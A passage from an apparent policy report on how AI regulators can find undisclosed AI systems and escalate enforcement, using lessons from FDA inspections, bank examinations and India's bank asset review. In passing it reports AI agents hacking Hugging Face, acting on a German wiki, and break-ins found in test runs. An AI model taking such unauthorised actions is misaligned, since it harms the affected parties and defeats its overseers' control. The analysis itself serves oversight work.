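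The FDA first tried surprise visits in India in January 2014. Newsweek (2019) describes how the official in charge booked the inspectors' travel through the US embassy because staff at the FDA's India office had been leaking plans to the industry. The first target was a factory owned by Ranbaxy, which was responsible for glass fragments in millions of cholesterol tablets. GMP Compliance's *Congressional Scrutiny on FDA's Foreign Inspection Program puts Pressure on Agency* reports that the visits exposed significant problems that had otherwise gone unnoticed, but the FDA ended the programme after 2015. The leaks suggest that AI regulators should also limit who knows about planned inspections, since many of the people qualified to inspect a developer will have friends who work there.

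The FDA began a second pilot in March 2022, this time with a comparison group. GAO had urged it in *Drug Safety* (2022) to design the study to measure the effect of notice. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) describes a plan for about 250 unannounced and 250 announced inspections across India and China. "Unannounced" means at most 72 hours' warning, and sometimes less than one hour, while the announced group gets at least eight weeks. The FDA will compare the number and type of violations, as well as the costs.

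Progress has been slow. By May 2024 the FDA had begun 114 inspections in India, 94 of them unannounced, and 28 in China, 16 of them unannounced. Travel restrictions and new Chinese security laws caused delays, and the agency decided that each unannounced visit needed two investigators for safety, although most earlier visits had used one. Sweeney said the pilot was about 61% complete in October 2025, with the evaluation still in progress. By March 2026 it was about 62% complete, according to *FDA official* (Eglovitch, 2026).

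So the best-designed study of the question has not yet produced an answer. The FDA finished an internal evaluation of the first phase in India in April 2023, but the findings GAO describes are mostly practical. Inspectors twice arrived to find another country's regulator already there. One factory had gone out of business, and staff at another said it was not ready for inspection. In those last two cases the inspectors moved to a different factory the next day, so arriving unannounced wasted fairly little time.

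In May 2025, before the full results were available, the FDA announced that it would make more surprise visits to foreign factories and stop letting its investigators accept travel arrangements from the firms they inspect. It argued that foreign inspections had found serious deficiencies more than twice as often as domestic ones, even though the foreign factories had advance warning. That is a good reason to inspect foreign factories more, but it is weak evidence about the effect of surprise, because it compares different factories in different countries. To measure the effect of notice, the FDA needs to compare similar factories that did and did not receive it.

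Finnish food inspections come closer to that comparison. In *Factors affecting effectiveness of food control inspections in food production establishments*, 16.2% of unannounced inspections resulted in a C, on a scale from A to D, compared with 6.5% of announced ones. A grades went to 37.8% of unannounced inspections and 50.6% of announced ones, though dairies got slightly more A grades on surprise visits. Inspectors may have been more likely to make surprise visits to the businesses they trusted least, which would explain some of the gap.

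Poor grades for storage hygiene were about nine times as common on surprise visits as on announced ones, and those for staff's protective clothing about eight times. A business can fix both in an afternoon if it knows that someone is coming. By analogy, surprise should matter most for what an AI developer can change quickly, such as which models are running and who has access to them, and less for last year's invoices, especially if a supplier holds copies. A supervisor could arrive without notice to record what is running, then schedule the interviews and document reviews that need particular people.

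Making an inspection a surprise does not make up for a weak inspector. Deccan Herald's *US lawmakers question FDA's drug inspection programme in India and China* reports that members of Congress analysed FDA inspections in the two countries from 2014 to 2024 and found that some inspectors reported problems on all or nearly all of their visits, while others rarely reported any. Some of the difference may be due to which factories each inspector visited. But if Larkfield's first audit was clean and its second was not, the supervisor should check who carried them out before concluding that Larkfield has become worse.

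A firm that has already hidden one system is an obvious candidate for an unannounced visit. However, Pink Sheet's *HHS OIG* reports that the FDA once revised its inspection manual to remove poor inspection history as a reason for unannounced visits abroad, and that the health department's inspector general criticised the change as likely to reduce such visits.

### What bank examinations reveal about unexamined reports

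American banks file quarterly accounts called call reports. These include provisions, which are charges against profit for expected loan losses. A troubled bank has a reason to understate its provisions, because this makes it look more profitable and may help it avoid restrictions. If examiners disagree with the provisions, they can make the bank file a corrected report.

Gunther and Moore (2000), in *Financial Statements and Reality*, used these corrections to study how honest the original reports had been. They took 24,519 year-end reports from 1996 to 1998, all from banks that had passed their previous examination, and compared the first published figures with those on file in May 2000. Banks had raised their provisions in 1% of the reports and lowered them in 0.17%. Where banks had raised provisions, the median provision rose from 0.25% to 0.52% of assets, and the average return on assets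 fell from 1.02% to 0.71%.

Examiners had just visited most of the banks that made corrections. The table shows the share of banks that raised their provisions. The last row is a simple average of the ten loan-quality groups in the study.

| Banks | Examined in the quarter after the report | Not examined in the following year |
|---|---|---|
| Worst tenth by loan quality | 9.6% | 1.5% |
| Best tenth by loan quality | 0.8% | 0% |
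| Average of all ten groups | 2.1% | 0.6% |

Among banks examined in that first quarter, 36% of those that examiners downgraded to problem status raised their provisions, against 1.4% of the rest.

The gap in the top row probably overstates the effect of an examination. Gunther and Moore sorted the banks using the corrected figures, so a bank whose examination revealed bad loans could land in the worst group as a result, while an unexamined bank with the same bad loans might stay in a better group. The averages largely avoid this problem, and they still show corrections almost four times as often at examined banks. If the two sets of banks were otherwise alike, about three-quarters of the unexamined banks' reports that an early examination would have corrected went uncorrected.

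The examined and unexamined banks may not have been alike, since supervisors have reason to start with the banks that worry them. In the other direction, Gunther and Moore (2002) point out in *Loss Underreporting and the Auditing Role of Bank Exams* that corrections understate what examinations achieve, because many banks put an examiner's findings into their next report instead of correcting the old one. Other evidence supports the general conclusion. O'Keefe and Hanweck, in *Loan-Loss Recognition*, compared the timing of loss recognition at examined and unexamined banks, reasoning that a systematic difference would show that examiners draw managers' attention to risky loans. Gunther and Moore cite work by O'Keefe, Hanweck and Dahl, which concluded that examinations influence when banks recognise losses on commercial and industrial loans.

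For an AI regulator, a lack of corrections is weak evidence that developers' inventories are accurate. Developers may rarely amend them only because nobody has compared them with anything. In a small example from the industry, Anthropic discovered the three break-ins in its test runs only when it went back and looked.

The 2002 paper found that examinations also led to corrections at highly rated banks, where problems were only beginning. In a downturn, more banks underreport their losses just as examiners are busy with the troubled ones. An AI supervisor who moves the whole inspection team to Larkfield could similarly miss the next omission at a developer with a good reputation.

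### Who should search

Larkfield's own staff should help because they know where its records are, but a firm can't vouch that its own search is complete. It may not even know what its systems have done. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that at least a week passed after the first problematic behaviour before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible for the hack. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

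OpenAI then invited three outside reviewers, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had planned on two days but asked them back twice, and they spent six days at its offices in total. They spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers and received over a thousand transcripts that OpenAI said were unredacted. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. The reviewers needed this access because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read. They relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them but warned that its work was often unreliable.

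OpenAI set the terms of the review. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked the reviewers to look only at 7 to 13 July. The reviewers say the official period began on 26 June, but nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. They had seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI had added. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's infrastructure directly. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although the reviewers state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report says otherwise.

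Within those limits, the review was valuable. It ran to 91 pages, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own report, and was candid about its weaknesses. But it was not a search for other incidents. The agreed scope excluded earlier incidents from training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and whether the breach was part of a broader pattern. Most of the agents' activity on the German wiki took place before 26 June, so even perfect answers to the agreed questions would probably not have revealed it. The Nightingale researchers, who found it, had chosen their own question and did not need OpenAI's permission.

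Critics have focused on independence. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that OpenAI's terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. David Krueger of the University of Montreal said that groups like METR depend on developers for access and have to protect the relationship. The reviewers partly confirm this. They write that they knew a harsh process might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Krueger wanted dozens of independent people with all the time and access they needed. Most cases may not require that much, but even with a small team, letting the regulator choose the investigators would remove much of the conflict of interest.

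Recent proposals would create a permanent body. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a US-led, industry-funded organisation to test frontier models before deployment. He modelled it partly on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokerage firms. Testing might be voluntary at first and later become a condition of release in the United States. According to Faegre Drinker, Bloomberg reported three days later that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a similar body that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

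Both proposals are mainly about testing models, which would help with correctness. A body that tests only what developers bring to it will not find a model that a developer never mentions. To check completeness, it would need the right to see computing and billing records, interview staff, and visit without an invitation. Industry funding is less of a problem if the fees are compulsory, so that no developer can withhold them after an unwelcome finding.

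The regulator should probably set the period and questions for the search, choose the searchers and decide what they publish. It could hire groups like METR for the technical work and bill the firm. The firm could correct errors and ask for trade secrets to be removed, but the regulator would have the final say.

Staffing may limit a regulator's search for hidden systems more than the law does. Between October 2021 and June 2024, the FDA hired 105 people into its main pool of drug investigators and lost 105, partly because of travel, pay and workload. An AI regulator would compete for staff with the companies it inspects. Until it has enough staff of its own, it may have to use reviews that developers commission. It should ask which dates, systems and questions the developer excluded from each review, and start its own search there.

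## Choosing how firmly to respond

The supervisor also has to decide whether to explain the rule and ask Larkfield for a corrected inventory, fine the company, or try to take a model out of use. A deceptive firm learns from too gentle a response that getting caught has few consequences, but if the response is too harsh, a careless firm that would gladly have fixed its records may start sending every question to its lawyers.

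The most influential theory about this choice is responsive regulation, which Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out in a 1992 book of that name. They advise regulators to begin with persuasion and get tougher only if it fails. This advice is harder to follow when a firm hides its systems, because the regulator may not be able to see whether the firm is cooperating.

### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to end an argument between people who thought companies obey the law only under threat and people who thought persuasion was enough. *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) describes the enforcement pyramid they proposed. Persuasion is at the base, followed by warnings, civil penalties, criminal penalties, licence suspension and, at the top, licence revocation. The regulator normally starts at the base and climbs only if a firm makes no genuine effort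 to comply. The pyramid narrows because most firms should respond early, so the regulator seldom needs the upper levels.

The severe sanction at the top matters even if the regulator never uses it. Braithwaite argues that when firms know a regulator can escalate, they have a reason to solve problems cooperatively at the base. A regulator that can only send letters doesn't give firms that reason.

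The regulator also has to return to a softer approach once a reluctant firm begins to comply, because a firm that expects tough treatment whatever it does has little reason to change. Gezelius (2019), in *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement*, describes this softening as the forgiving side of the strategy.

### The game behind the pyramid

The strategy comes from game theory, where it is called tit for tat. A player cooperates first, then copies the other player's last move. The table gives invented payoffs for a firm that decides each year whether to disclose its new systems.

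| | Regulator persuades | Regulator punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Firm discloses | 3 | 0 |
| Firm hides | 4 | 1 |

If the firm and the regulator meet only once, the firm does better by hiding, whatever the regulator does. A regulator who expects this will punish, and the firm gets a payoff of 1 when it could have had 3.

Repeated meetings change the result. Suppose the regulator plays tit for tat and can see what the firm does. A firm that always hides gets 4 in the first year and 1 in every later year. After two years it has 5, while a firm that always discloses has 6, and the gap grows every year after that. Both sides do well as long as the firm expects to keep dealing with the regulator. Baldwin and Black point out that in some industries the two sides meet too rarely for this to work.

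### Why concealment is a hard case

Now suppose the regulator discovers hidden deployments only through audits, which have the 30% detection probability used earlier. The regulator punishes for one year after each discovery and otherwise keeps persuading. A firm that always hides then gets a payoff of 4 in about 70% of years and 1 in the other 30%, an average of 3.1. Disclosing earns 3, so the firm does better by hiding. With these payoffs, tit for tat deters hiding only if the detection probability is above one in three.

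The regulator can respond by being slower to forgive. If it stays tough for two years after each find, the firm escapes punishment only in years that follow two years without a find, which is 49% of the time. The firm's average payoff falls to about 2.5, and disclosure is again its better choice. If a heavier penalty instead lowers the firm's payoff in a punished year from 1 to −1, a detection probability of just over 20% is enough to make disclosure the better choice. But both changes also hurt firms that made honest mistakes and give a deceptive firm more reason to spend money on avoiding detection.

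Apparent cooperation makes the choice even harder, because a firm can answer emails promptly, welcome inspectors and fix every problem they raise while running a model the inspectors don't know about. The regulator would see a cooperative firm and stay at the base of the enforcement pyramid.

Baldwin and Black found the same difficulty in British fisheries. Boats land their catch at many sites, inspectors see only a small share of landings, and the quota system relies heavily on what fishermen report. Under-reporting was extensive, and nobody could determine how many offences went undetected. Baldwin and Black object that responsive regulation explains how to treat a known offender but offers little help in finding one. This objection is sound, so an AI regulator should not treat the pyramid as a substitute for the searches described in the previous section.

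The regulator can also make the opposite mistake and punish an honest omission. Suppose Larkfield sincerely believes that its ninth model falls outside the rule, but the regulator treats the omission as hiding and punishes the company. Larkfield's managers may then stop volunteering information, which the regulator takes as more hiding. Neither side meant to start a fight, but tit for tat keeps it going. Asking for an explanation before retaliating takes little effort and can prevent this.

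### Firms with different motives

Ayres and Braithwaite assumed that firms respond to regulatory pressure. Baldwin and Black object that competition or an industry's culture often matters more. If most offenders in an industry are unlikely to listen to advice, starting with advice wastes time, and the regulator does better to work out what sort of firm it is facing.

Braithwaite later accepted much of this. In Baldwin and Black's account, his revised approach still starts with negotiation. Regulators then keep negotiating with "virtuous" firms, use deterrence against calculating ones, and stop incompetent or irrational ones from operating, for example by revoking their licences.

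The revision fits hidden deployments quite well, since a disputed rule and a deliberate deception call for different treatment. But it requires the regulator to tell the firms apart. After the audit, the regulator thought Larkfield was 60% likely to be careless and 24% likely to be concealing things. Deterrence would probably be the wrong choice at that point, but the regulator can't be sure. This is a reason to begin with steps that are useful whichever explanation is true, such as demanding records.

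AI developers also face unusually strong competition, and a firm racing to release the next model may care more about a month's delay than about a moderate fine. The regulator should therefore ask what the firm gained by hiding the system. If the firm avoided a six-week assessment, it may consider a small fine worth paying for the time saved.

### Catastrophic risks and fairness

If a hidden system could cause a catastrophe, climbing the pyramid step by step may take too long. Baldwin and Black say regulators may need to go straight to the upper levels. Some scholars reply that persuasion should still come first where possible, because firms comply more willingly with a regulator they consider fair.

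Both sides can be right if the regulator separates containing a system from punishing the firm, much as the US drug regulator separates deciding whether to rely on a firm's data from punishing the firm. A regulator can order a dangerous model out of use on the first day, before deciding whether anyone lied, and take more time to decide on a penalty. The firm may still see the order as a punishment, so the regulator should explain that it isn't one.

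The legal scholar Karen Yeung argues that the pyramid can be unfair, because the response depends on how cooperative the firm is rather than how serious the offence was. A firm that hid a dangerous model but then apologised might get a warning, while one that failed to report a note-taking tool and argued about it might get a fine. Published guidelines would help, for instance by setting a minimum response for each level of danger. Baldwin and Black warn that guidelines can become costly and rigid. For AI the benefits seem to outweigh these drawbacks, because there are few leading developers and each will notice how the regulator treated the others.

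### What regulators can actually do

A regulator may stay at the bottom of the pyramid for reasons unrelated to the firm. Baldwin and Black list several, including too few staff, weak legal powers, fear of political trouble, and too little evidence to prosecute. Courts may impose fines too low to deter firms. A sanction can also be so severe that nobody believes the regulator would use it, such as revoking a major utility's licence.

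*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit that oversees the riskiest AI models as small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. It cites a recommendation that the AI Office have at least 160 staff for this work by 2030. Taking a popular model off the European market would hurt the businesses that rely on it, so a developer may doubt that the Commission would do it.

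Several regulators may also send the same firm conflicting messages. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as the three states with frontier AI laws. A developer negotiating patiently with one state while another threatens to sue will learn little about whether regulators treat cooperative firms better.

Defenders of the theory reply that the state doesn't have to act alone. Braithwaite says regulation needs third parties to prevent capture by business, and later proposed that weak regulators escalate by bringing in other organisations. Some such organisations could help regulate AI. The Nightingale researchers found what no regulator is known to have found, and a cloud provider or an insurer may have more influence over a developer than a small government office.

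Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, suggests that the pyramid appealed to inspectors partly because it justified the professional discretion they wanted. It appealed to scholars, he suggests, because it offered practical improvements without reopening political arguments about how to regulate capitalism. In his view, its popularity led researchers to reduce a broad theory to the pyramid and neglect the questions of value that were central to Ayres and Braithwaite.

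Braithwaite himself calls the parts of the theory about listening more fundamental than the pyramid. Mascini's criticism doesn't show that gradual escalation fails, but it does identify a limit that an AI supervisor could easily overlook. A well-designed escalation ladder helps enforce existing disclosure rules, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether those rules cover the right systems or whether some internal systems should be running at all.

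### Whether responsive regulation works

Jeroen van der Heijden searched more than 1,000 journal articles that cite *Responsive Regulation* and found 30 that directly measured how responsive regulation performed. Some described the same case, which left 24 distinct cases. According to Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)*, it did better than the alternatives in eight, worse in six, and gave mixed results in ten. The mixed results include cases where it made no difference and cases where the outcome depended on how inspectors applied it or how firms experienced it.

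Eight favourable findings against six are weak evidence for the strategy, and Van der Heijden's own summary is "it depends". If the strategy were no better than its alternatives and had an even chance of success in each of those 14 cases, it would succeed in at least eight about 40% of the time. The successes include higher tax revenue in Florida and larger energy savings at Chinese firms, but half of the favourable findings came without numbers. Many studies also covered fewer than five years, which may be too short.

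The review reports that firms tend to see regulators as harsher than they intend to be, and that firms that know the rules least may take escalation as bullying. Getting tougher can backfire past a certain level of formality, especially with firms that were already sceptical. Van der Heijden suggests explaining the strategy at the start, so that a firm can recognise the next step when it comes. An AI regulator could publish its escalation steps and state in each letter which step the letter represents.

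Compliance across an industry may fall if firms think the regulator is too lenient to follow through, and an early fine sometimes has symbolic value. Where the rule of law is weak, firms may treat a friendly regulator as easy to manipulate, so the regulator may need to act firmly from the start.

Regulators who concentrate on escalation may choose easy cases and avoid hard ones, and outsiders are more likely to report minor violations they can see than dangerous ones that are hard to see. An AI regulator could therefore spend its first year penalising unregistered chatbots and never investigate a hidden internal model. Van der Heijden also notes that some firms have all the required procedures on paper but do not apply them. Monitoring keeps these firms alert better than sanctions do.

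Braithwaite cites favourable evidence from *What works?*, a 2016 systematic review of corporate crime deterrence by Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues. It combined the results of studies on laws, punishments, inspections and other regulatory measures. Combinations of measures reduced offending more clearly than single measures, which mostly had weak or inconsistent effects.

This supports giving a regulator several tools, but a study of combined measures does not show that they work because they are used in order of severity. If a study counts only the violations that authorities discovered, the count can fall after a penalty because firms comply more or because they hide violations better. The evidence on deterrence is therefore probably least reliable for concealment, the offence at issue here.

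### The powers that exist in late 2026

The European Union has the most complete set of powers, and they already resemble an enforcement pyramid. For general-purpose models, the AI Office may begin with a structured dialogue, a discussion with the provider before any formal demand. It can then request documents and information. Even this mild step comes with a threat, because the European Commission's *Article 91* requires the request to state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

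If the answers are insufficient, *Article 92* lets the Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) says the requested access may include the model's weights and every level of access the provider's employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators looked at. That should make it harder for a firm to work out which tests to prepare for.

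Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a provider comply with certain duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider can instead offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, which the Commission can make binding. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Negligence is enough for a fine, so a firm with a poor inventory could be fined even if it deceived no one.

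In 2026 the EU added stronger powers over AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. *Article 75a*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets officials enter business premises, copy records, question staff, seal rooms and order a firm to retain data. Under *Article 75c*, the Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover to make a firm submit to an inspection or answer properly. For a firm with an annual turnover of €10 billion, that is about €1.4 million a day, which would take 219 days to reach 3% of annual turnover. Daily penalties are a more believable threat than a recall because the regulator can stop them as soon as the firm complies.

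Officials can use these inspection powers only on premises in the Union, while many leading developers keep their headquarters and much of their staff in the United States. The powers also enforce the Act's rules on AI systems, and few of those rules clearly apply to an internal coding agent. An order to withdraw a model from the market may have no effect on one used only internally, unless the courts decide that internal use counts as placing it on the market. For a purely internal model, the fine is probably the strongest European sanction that would have much effect.

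The Commission can start gently and still impose a fine later. It has five years from the conduct, or from the day the conduct ends if it is continuing. An information request or even an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts that period, up to a total of ten years. The Commission can also reopen a case it closed on the basis of misleading information. A draft regulation would set similar time limits for the newer powers over AI systems, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*.

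So far, the Commission has publicly used mainly the lower steps. The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about their safety incidents, including how many there had been. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter that urges the EU to follow such requests with "the full escalation ladder" and to build the capacity to verify what developers declare. Building that capacity deserves priority because a regulator that can't check developers' answers won't know when to escalate.

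American powers are less evenly spread. California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation of SB 53. That is 0.2% of revenue for a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the level at which the law's heavier duties begin. The European maximum for the same firm would be at least 15 times as much. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, the most prominent incident of the year. OpenAI had opposed the law but later asked the state to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

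California has also begun to develop the middle of its enforcement pyramid. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), two new laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, create a state-recognised framework for AI audits and independent verification organisations. Such auditors could eventually give the state a response that is stronger than a letter but short of a lawsuit.

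Export controls are the harshest federal tool in the United States. The June 2026 controls on two Anthropic models restricted some internal use, which a European market ban might not do. But export controls exist to protect national security and foreign policy, and no American disclosure rule makes them a penalty for failing to report a system. Using them that way would invite a legal challenge. It would also teach developers that they could lose the use of a powerful model if they tell the government about it.

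### A ladder for AI supervisors

The ladder below is a proposal that applies Ayres and Braithwaite's idea to existing powers. No regulator has adopted it, and no study has tested whether this order works better than another.

| Step | Response | European power | American power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask for an explanation and a corrected inventory | Structured dialogue | Informal inquiry |
| 2 | Demand records, with a penalty for false answers | Information request; order to retain data | Investigative subpoena from California's attorney general |
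| 3 | Search and test independently | Model evaluation; inspection of premises | No routine power under SB 53 |
| 4 | Bind the firm to specific repairs | Binding commitments; daily penalties | Court-approved settlement |
| 5 | Fine the firm | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Up to $1 million per violation of SB 53 |
| 6 | Restrict the model | Withdrawal or recall | Export controls, on national security grounds |

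Steps 2 and 3 come before any penalty because they help the regulator detect hidden deployments. In the game above, raising the detection probability from 30% to 40% was enough to make disclosure the better choice, even with the same punishment. A regulator with few staff should therefore assign them to these steps before litigation.

Europe also has a measure between the first two steps. Christoph notes that the Commission promises more trust, and fewer information requests, to companies that sign its code of practice. A signatory that left a model off its report could lose that advantage straight away, without a finding of guilt, and would notice the extra requests.

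If the system is dangerous, the regulator is justified in going to step 6 at once, whatever the reason for the omission. The Commission can order urgent interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings if there is an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage. For an internal model, the supervisor may have to ask the firm to suspend it voluntarily, and a refusal would be a good reason to escalate the rest of the response.

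### Where each explanation should enter

The four explanations for an undisclosed system call for different initial responses. These responses are based on judgments about what each explanation implies, not on findings from the studies above.

The regulator should start at step 1 with a firm that relied on a disputed reading of the rule. It explains its reading, asks for the missing system and any others left out for the same reason, and publishes the interpretation so that other developers can follow it. A fine would punish the firm for the regulator's unclear drafting. If the firm still refuses to comply after the regulator has settled the question, the regulator can move up the steps quickly. Gezelius argues that tit for tat is most likely to succeed where people think the law is right, which is another reason to try persuasion first.

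When the problem is a poor inventory, the regulator should start at step 2. Persuasion alone won't help much, because the firm may promise a complete list in good faith and be unable to produce one. The regulator should demand the underlying records, set a deadline for a new inventory, and check it against computing bills. It could fine the firm for negligence, but it would do better to wait and fine the firm only if it misses the deadline or repeats the mistake. If the firm can't keep track of its systems, the regulator may have to limit how many the firm runs, which is close to Braithwaite's advice for incompetent firms.

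If one team decided to conceal a deployment, the regulator should go to step 3 for that team and stay at step 2 for the rest of the firm. It should inspect everything the team runs and rerun the tests the team reported. If managers hand over the team's messages and change the procedure that let the team conceal the deployment, binding commitments may be enough. If they protect the team, they are taking part in the concealment.

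If management directed the concealment, the regulator should start at step 5 and also carry out the searches in step 3. Commitments are a poor remedy because they depend on the word of the people who lied. The regulator should still fine less than the maximum for a first offence, so that the threat of a heavier penalty can deter the managers from doing it again. If they keep hiding systems, the regulator can impose further fines under Article 101 and, where the law allows, restrict the model.

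The regulator often won't know which explanation is true, but the early steps can help it find out. Suppose it formally asks Larkfield whether there are any other undeclared systems, Larkfield says no, and a search then finds a tenth. The regulator might expect this sequence at 1% of candid firms, 10% of careless ones and 50% of concealing ones. Given the probabilities after the audit, the chance that Larkfield is concealing things rises from 24% to 66%. A fine for concealment, which would have been hard to defend before the question, is now much easier to defend.

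The regulator's choice of first response also affects how firms argue. If a dispute over a rule leads to a conversation but concealment leads to a fine, firms have an incentive to say the rule was unclear. This is another reason to discount legal interpretations that firms write after a hidden deployment is discovered.

The regulator should ease its response only on the basis of things it can verify. Supplying bills that reveal a system the regulator had not found is strong evidence of cooperation, because a firm that was still hiding things would be unlikely to do it. A polite letter is weak evidence. Once it has strong evidence, the regulator can drop a threatened fine or end daily penalties while continuing to inspect, without having to trust the firm's inventory again.

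## What happened when bank and drug regulators escalated

No AI regulator has escalated far enough to show how developers respond to the stronger measures. Bank and drug regulators have, and some of their cases include a record of what the firms reported afterwards. Tougher supervision usually exposed hidden losses and false data. It was less effective at keeping the same firms honest in later years, and in India it missed a method of concealment that banks were already using.

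### India's asset quality review

Indian banks had avoided reporting bad loans for years, partly because their supervisor had allowed it. In 2008 the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, expected the global financial crisis to hurt borrowers, so it let banks ease the terms of a struggling borrower's loan without classifying the loan as bad. This raised the banks' reported profits, because a bank must make provisions against a loan it reports as bad.

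The Government of India's *Regulatory Forbearance*, a chapter of its Economic Survey for 2020–21, argues that the RBI should have ended this relief in 2011, when the economy had recovered, instead of in 2015. By 2015, banks had eased the terms of 6.94% of their loans, up from 0.74% in 2008, but the share they reported as bad had risen only from 2.2% to 4.3%. Banks also avoided reporting bad loans by evergreening, which means lending to failing borrowers so that they appear to repay.

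In 2015 the RBI's governor, Raghuram Rajan, ordered an asset quality review of the whole industry. Its inspectors had a test that did not depend on any one bank's judgment. If several banks had lent to a company on similar terms and one had classified its loan as bad, the inspectors made the others do the same. They also read the banks' internal books, checked borrowers' public accounts and looked for signs of evergreening. An AI regulator could make a similar comparison. If four developers use similar internal coding agents and only three declare them, the regulator could ask the fourth why it did not.

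The RBI then made banks publish the gap between their own figures and its inspectors' if the missing provisions exceeded 15% of the bank's published profit, or if the missing bad loans exceeded 15% of the increase in bad loans it had reported that year. In *Why Do Banks Hide Losses?*, Flanagan and Purnanandam (2019) collected these disclosures from 37 banks for the financial years ending in March 2016 and March 2017. Of the 37 banks, 32 had a gap large enough to require disclosure in at least one of the two years.

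Together the banks had left out $20 billion of bad loans. The missing provisions would have cut their combined reported profits for the two years by 58%, from $9.2 billion to about $4 billion. Flanagan and Purnanandam say most of the gap came from failing to recognise obvious defaults, though some of it may reflect honest disagreement about which borrowers would recover.

Publication also worked as a penalty. Over the five days around the first announcements, shares in banks that disclosed a gap fell by 6% relative to the market, while other banks' shares rose by 1%. Investors evidently had not known how much the banks were hiding. The gaps shrank considerably over the next two years, which could mean that banks had become more honest or that they were hiding loans where inspectors did not look.

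### Which banks hid more

Flanagan and Purnanandam found no meaningful link between a bank's capital and its hidden loans, even though banks short of capital have the most to lose from admitting a loss. Ownership mattered more. Banks understated their bad loans by 27% more when the share held by foreign investment institutions was one standard deviation higher. Among private banks the figure was 39%, and among state-owned banks foreign ownership made no difference. The effect was also larger at banks that paid their chief executives more.

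Their explanation is that distant investors know little about individual loans, so they judge and reward managers by the reported figures. A manager then gains more from a false figure, and shareholders are less likely to catch it. Domestic institutions, which are closer to the borrowers, had no such effect, and neither did the size or independence of the board.

Foreign investors may, for some other reason, prefer banks that hide more. To address this, Flanagan and Purnanandam used the fact that many foreign funds buy whatever is in a popular share index. They still found a strong effect when they compared banks inside and outside the index. This helps, but the evidence comes from 37 banks in one country, and the banks in the index differ from the rest in size and in how easily investors can trade their shares.

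Banks with a Reserve Bank of India (RBI) official on the board understated their bad loans by 28% less than banks without one. This gives some support for placing a supervisor inside an AI company, but the difference may partly reflect state ownership, because the law gives state-owned banks an RBI nominee.

The finding about pay is probably the most useful for AI. A developer's investors mostly see release dates, revenue and benchmark scores, and its staff often own shares. A supervisor who finds a hidden deployment should ask whose bonus depended on the schedule that disclosure would have delayed.

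### Yes Bank

Yes Bank, a private lender, had some of the largest gaps between the bad loans it reported and those the RBI counted. By its own disclosures, it reported 7.5 billion rupees of bad loans for the year to March 2016, while the RBI counted 49 billion. The next year it reported 20 billion and the RBI counted 84 billion. In 2018 the RBI refused to let the bank's founder, Rana Kapoor, stay on as chief executive beyond January 2019.

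In February 2019, Yes Bank announced that the RBI had found no gap in its figures for the year to March 2018, and its shares rose about 30% in a day. Nine months later, it disclosed a gap of 33 billion rupees for the year to March 2019. In March 2020, the RBI took control of the bank, limited withdrawals and arranged a rescue led by the State Bank of India.

The table shows the share of loans that Yes Bank and another private lender, Lakshmi Vilas Bank, reported as bad. The RBI had to rescue both.

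| Year to March | Yes Bank | Lakshmi Vilas Bank |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.76% | 1.97% |
| 2017 | 1.52% | 2.67% |
| 2018 | 1.28% | 9.98% |
| 2019 | 3.22% | 15.30% |
| 2020 | 16.80% | 25.39% |

The Government of India argues that most of these loans dated from before 2015, so a thorough review would have produced the large increases in its first years. It says the gap the review found at Yes Bank was only about 5% of the bank's loans. By contrast, 38% to 52% of the bank's lending between 2009 and 2015 showed signs of evergreening, depending on the indicator used. The two indicators were loans to companies whose income did not cover their interest payments, and lending to such companies through related firms.

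These indicators overstate the number of bad loans, because a company can fail to cover its interest for a year or two and then recover. Yes Bank may also have made some of its worst loans after the review. But the 16.8% of loans it eventually reported as bad is more than three times the share the review found.

Investors gave the clean result for 2018 much more weight than it deserved. After two years of large gaps, it could mean that the bank had stopped hiding loans, or only that the inspectors had already found the ones that were easy to find.

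### Lending through a related company

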